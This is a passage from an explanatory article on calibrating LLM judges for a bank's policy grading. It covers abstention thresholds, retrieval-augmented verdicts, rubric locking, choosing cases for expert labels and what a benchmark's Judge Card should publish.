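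On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the probability that GPT-4 assigned to its chosen verdict separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of 0.642, and the imitated annotators raised this to 0.723. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the examples random labels, and the AUROC was still 0.705. Most of the gain didn't depend on imitating real people, and may have come simply from averaging over varied prompts. On a set of summaries, however, random labels barely changed the AUROC, so the evidence is mixed.

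The additional prompts also add little for their cost. On Chatbot Arena, using five prompts instead of one raised the share of accepted pairs from 60.9% to 63.2% but cost more than four times as much.

Human annotators agreed less on the pairs that the judges declined to decide, with 81.5% siding with the majority, compared with 90.2% on the ones they decided. The judges do abstain more on subjective pairs, but 81.5% is still substantial agreement, so a case shouldn't be labeled "ambiguous" just because the judges abstained.

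Two later papers by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad extend the idea. *SCOPE* (2026) also covers choices between two answers, with a confidence measure designed to cancel the judge's preference bias. It leaves rubric-based scoring, which the bank needs, to future work. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) covers single verdicts on whether a factual answer is correct. If the judge is unsure, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. It then uses a second threshold to decide whether to accept the new verdict or flag the case for human review. The researchers mention human review but did not implement it.

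Searching for missing facts can help a great deal. With a permitted error rate of 20%, Qwen3-8B accepted 7% of its verdicts on one set of questions without search and 82% with it. A bank could do the same by retrieving the earlier conversation or a product's description. But the gains depend on a high permitted error rate. At 5%, none of the four judges accepted more than 21% of verdicts on any dataset, and most accepted almost none.

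The guarantee in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments search many pairs and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts. If enough pairs are tried, one will look safe by luck. The paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for the search. In the main results, the average error rate over 100 splits stayed within the target for every combination of judge and dataset, but an average can't show how often individual splits exceeded the target, which is what Jung and colleagues counted.

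### When the guarantee lapses

Both calculations assume that the labelled cases and future ones are drawn at random from the same source. Mild departures from this assumption may be harmless. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on another, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later. On average, fewer than half of the top results were the same, but the error rates stayed below the targets.

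Rewording the policy changes the judge's prompt, so it can change the verdicts, the confidence scores and the relation between them. A new wording therefore requires a new calibration, as Badshah and colleagues state for any change of task, judge model or model under test. If the new wording means the same as the old, the officers' labels remain correct, and the bank only has to run the judge on the 400 replies again and recalculate the threshold. If the requirements have changed, the officers must also relabel every reply that the change could affect. If the bank used those 400 replies to decide how to reword the policy, it needs new ones, because the new wording will fit the old replies better than it fits others.

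The limit also applies to accepted verdicts as a whole. Suppose 4% of accepted replies concern the bank's own funds and the judge gets half of them wrong. Those mistakes add only 2 percentage points to the overall error rate, which could easily stay under a 5% limit.

Unlike counting flips, this approach accounts for errors that every framing shares, such as those caused by self-preference, because the officers' labels come from outside the judge. If the judge confidently passes many of its own bad replies, no threshold will meet the target, and the bank will learn this before it relies on the judge. The SURE grading pipeline also tuned its threshold on labelled answers, but its savings in manual work came without a limit of this kind.

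### Locking the rubric

In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to remove the judge's freedom to interpret the rubric, whereas escalation leaves the rubric as it is. Before grading, a language model converts the rubric into a fixed checklist, with rules about the evidence each item needs. The system then computes a hash of the result, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character.

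For each text, the judge marks every checklist item 0, 1 or 2 and copies out supporting quotations. A program verifies that the quotations really appear in the text. If $\mu$ is the average mark for one trait, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the top score, the program calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(1 + (S-1)\mu\big)$$

An average of 0.75 converts to 4.75 on a six-point scale, which rounds to 5. The program caps the score if too few quotations pass the check. A final step adjusts the scores to match the distribution of human scores on a labelled set.

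Hong and colleagues tested RULERS with rubrics in their original order, in reverse order and in paraphrase, using GPT-4o mini on two sets of essays and one of summaries. They report that reversing the order sharply reduced a plain prompt's agreement with human graders, especially on one essay set, but hardly affected RULERS. RULERS also had the highest agreement under every version of the rubric.

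These results are promising, but they measure agreement over a whole dataset and don't count flips. The final adjustment might also hide an effect of wording. If a paraphrase made the judge harsher on every essay, and the researchers refitted the adjustment for each version, matching the scores to the human distribution would remove the harshness.

Locking itself contributes less than the headline results suggest. The measure here is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

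| Version of RULERS (GPT-4o mini) | ASAP 2.0 essays | SummHF summaries | DREsS essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Without locking | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Without checking quotations | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Without the final adjustment | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The adjustment matters most, but the rest of the system also contributes. When the researchers gave the plain prompt a similar adjustment, it reached 0.54 on the ASAP essays, well below the full system.

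A more basic objection is that locking makes a reading repeatable but not necessarily correct. The bank's checklist might ask, "Does the reply name a type of product and recommend it to this user?" The judge could then pass the reply about people her age every time, because the reply speaks of people in general. An officer who thinks the hint is a suggestion would disagree with every verdict, even though the flip rate would be zero. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that locking "may faithfully preserve an imperfect specification."

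Their own check shows how arbitrary the locked version can be. They converted each rubric three times with GPT-4o, and every conversion produced 20 items, almost all supported by the original rubric. But for the summaries, the number of items that required a sentence-level quotation averaged 11.7 with a standard deviation of 7.2, so the three checklists differed quite a lot in the evidence they required. Locking any one of them would make it stable, but would also move some of the instability from the grading, where an ensemble can detect it, to the conversion, where users will see it only if they convert the rubric more than once.

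The bank should therefore finalize its rubric only after it has used several wordings to find the disputed readings and the policy's owner has settled them in writing.

A long checklist may also be unnecessary. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and attempts to elicit harmful responses. A single rubric in one prompt was the most accurate. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse, and rubrics refined by a language model often added noise. These results don't directly contradict *RULERS*, which also checks quotations and adjusts its scores to match human ones, and they concern accuracy rather than stability under rewording. But they are a good reason to test a plain, well-written rubric before building anything more elaborate.

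### Which cases to send to experts

Suppose the officers have time to label only a tenth of the flagged replies. The replies with the most evenly divided verdicts aren't always the best ones to send them, because some verdicts are divided where the officers themselves disagree, and more labels won't change that. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates this disagreement among experts from the judge's uncertainty about what the experts would say.

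The method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of labels and adds the real ones. Suppose the prediction counts as five labels, and two replies each have an estimated 50% chance that an officer would call them a violation. Twenty officers have already labelled the first reply and split evenly, so one more "violation" label moves its estimate from 50% to 52%. Nobody has labelled the second, so one "violation" label moves its estimate from 50% to 58%. A ranking by total uncertainty treats the two replies equally, although a label on the second is clearly more useful.

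Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs went to experts, choosing them by the judge's ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But a much simpler rule, labelling whichever pair has the fewest labels so far, removed almost as much error as choosing by ignorance (14.3 units, compared with 15.0). The judge's ignorance was roughly the same for all the pairs, so the number of existing labels was almost the only useful information. Until someone tests the method on more varied cases, the bank can reasonably start with the simple rule.

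Asking the judge how confident it is would have been a poor substitute. In another of Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of rolling biased dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias and 15 when it nearly revealed the answer.

The bank needs a separate set of labels for the upper limit on errors. These must come from a random sample of all replies, including those on which every framing agreed. A set of the most puzzling replies wouldn't resemble future traffic and would contain few of the confident errors that the framings share.

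### What a benchmark should publish

Readers of a benchmark can't rerun its judge with other wordings unless its makers publish what they used. Weng and colleagues propose a Judge Card that would include their Policy Invariance Score. Listing the separate measurements lets a reader see whether a judge is noisy, sensitive to wording or unresponsive to the policy. A card for the bank's judge might look like this, again with invented numbers.

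| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge and settings | model version, temperature, surrounding software, date of test |
| Framings | full text of all five, and the names of the people who checked that they are equivalent |
| Rerun noise | 3% |
| Flips between framings | 7%, or 4 points above rerun noise; the largest effect came from moving the exception |
| Flips on clear cases | 3 points above rerun noise |
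| Strict to lenient policy | changed 90% of the verdicts that should change, and 4% of those that should not |
| Unreadable answers | 0.5%, counted separately |
| Relation to the tested systems | different model family from the chatbot |
| Check against human labels | 7 errors in 280 accepted verdicts, upper limit 4.6% |

The flip rate and the rerun noise belong side by side, so that readers can subtract one from the other.

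RAND's open-source *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) can automate some of these tests. It generates and runs configurable tests on any combination of judge model and rubric. RAND describes the tests as targeting ambiguities and nuances in the content being graded, so a benchmark's makers would need to check that their configuration also varies the wording of the rubric. A judge that grades reworded replies consistently can still change its verdict when the rubric is reworded.

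Publishing the verdict for every case, framing and run would be better still. Other researchers could then recalculate the flip rates, apply a different voting rule, or have people label the cases where the verdict changed with the framing.
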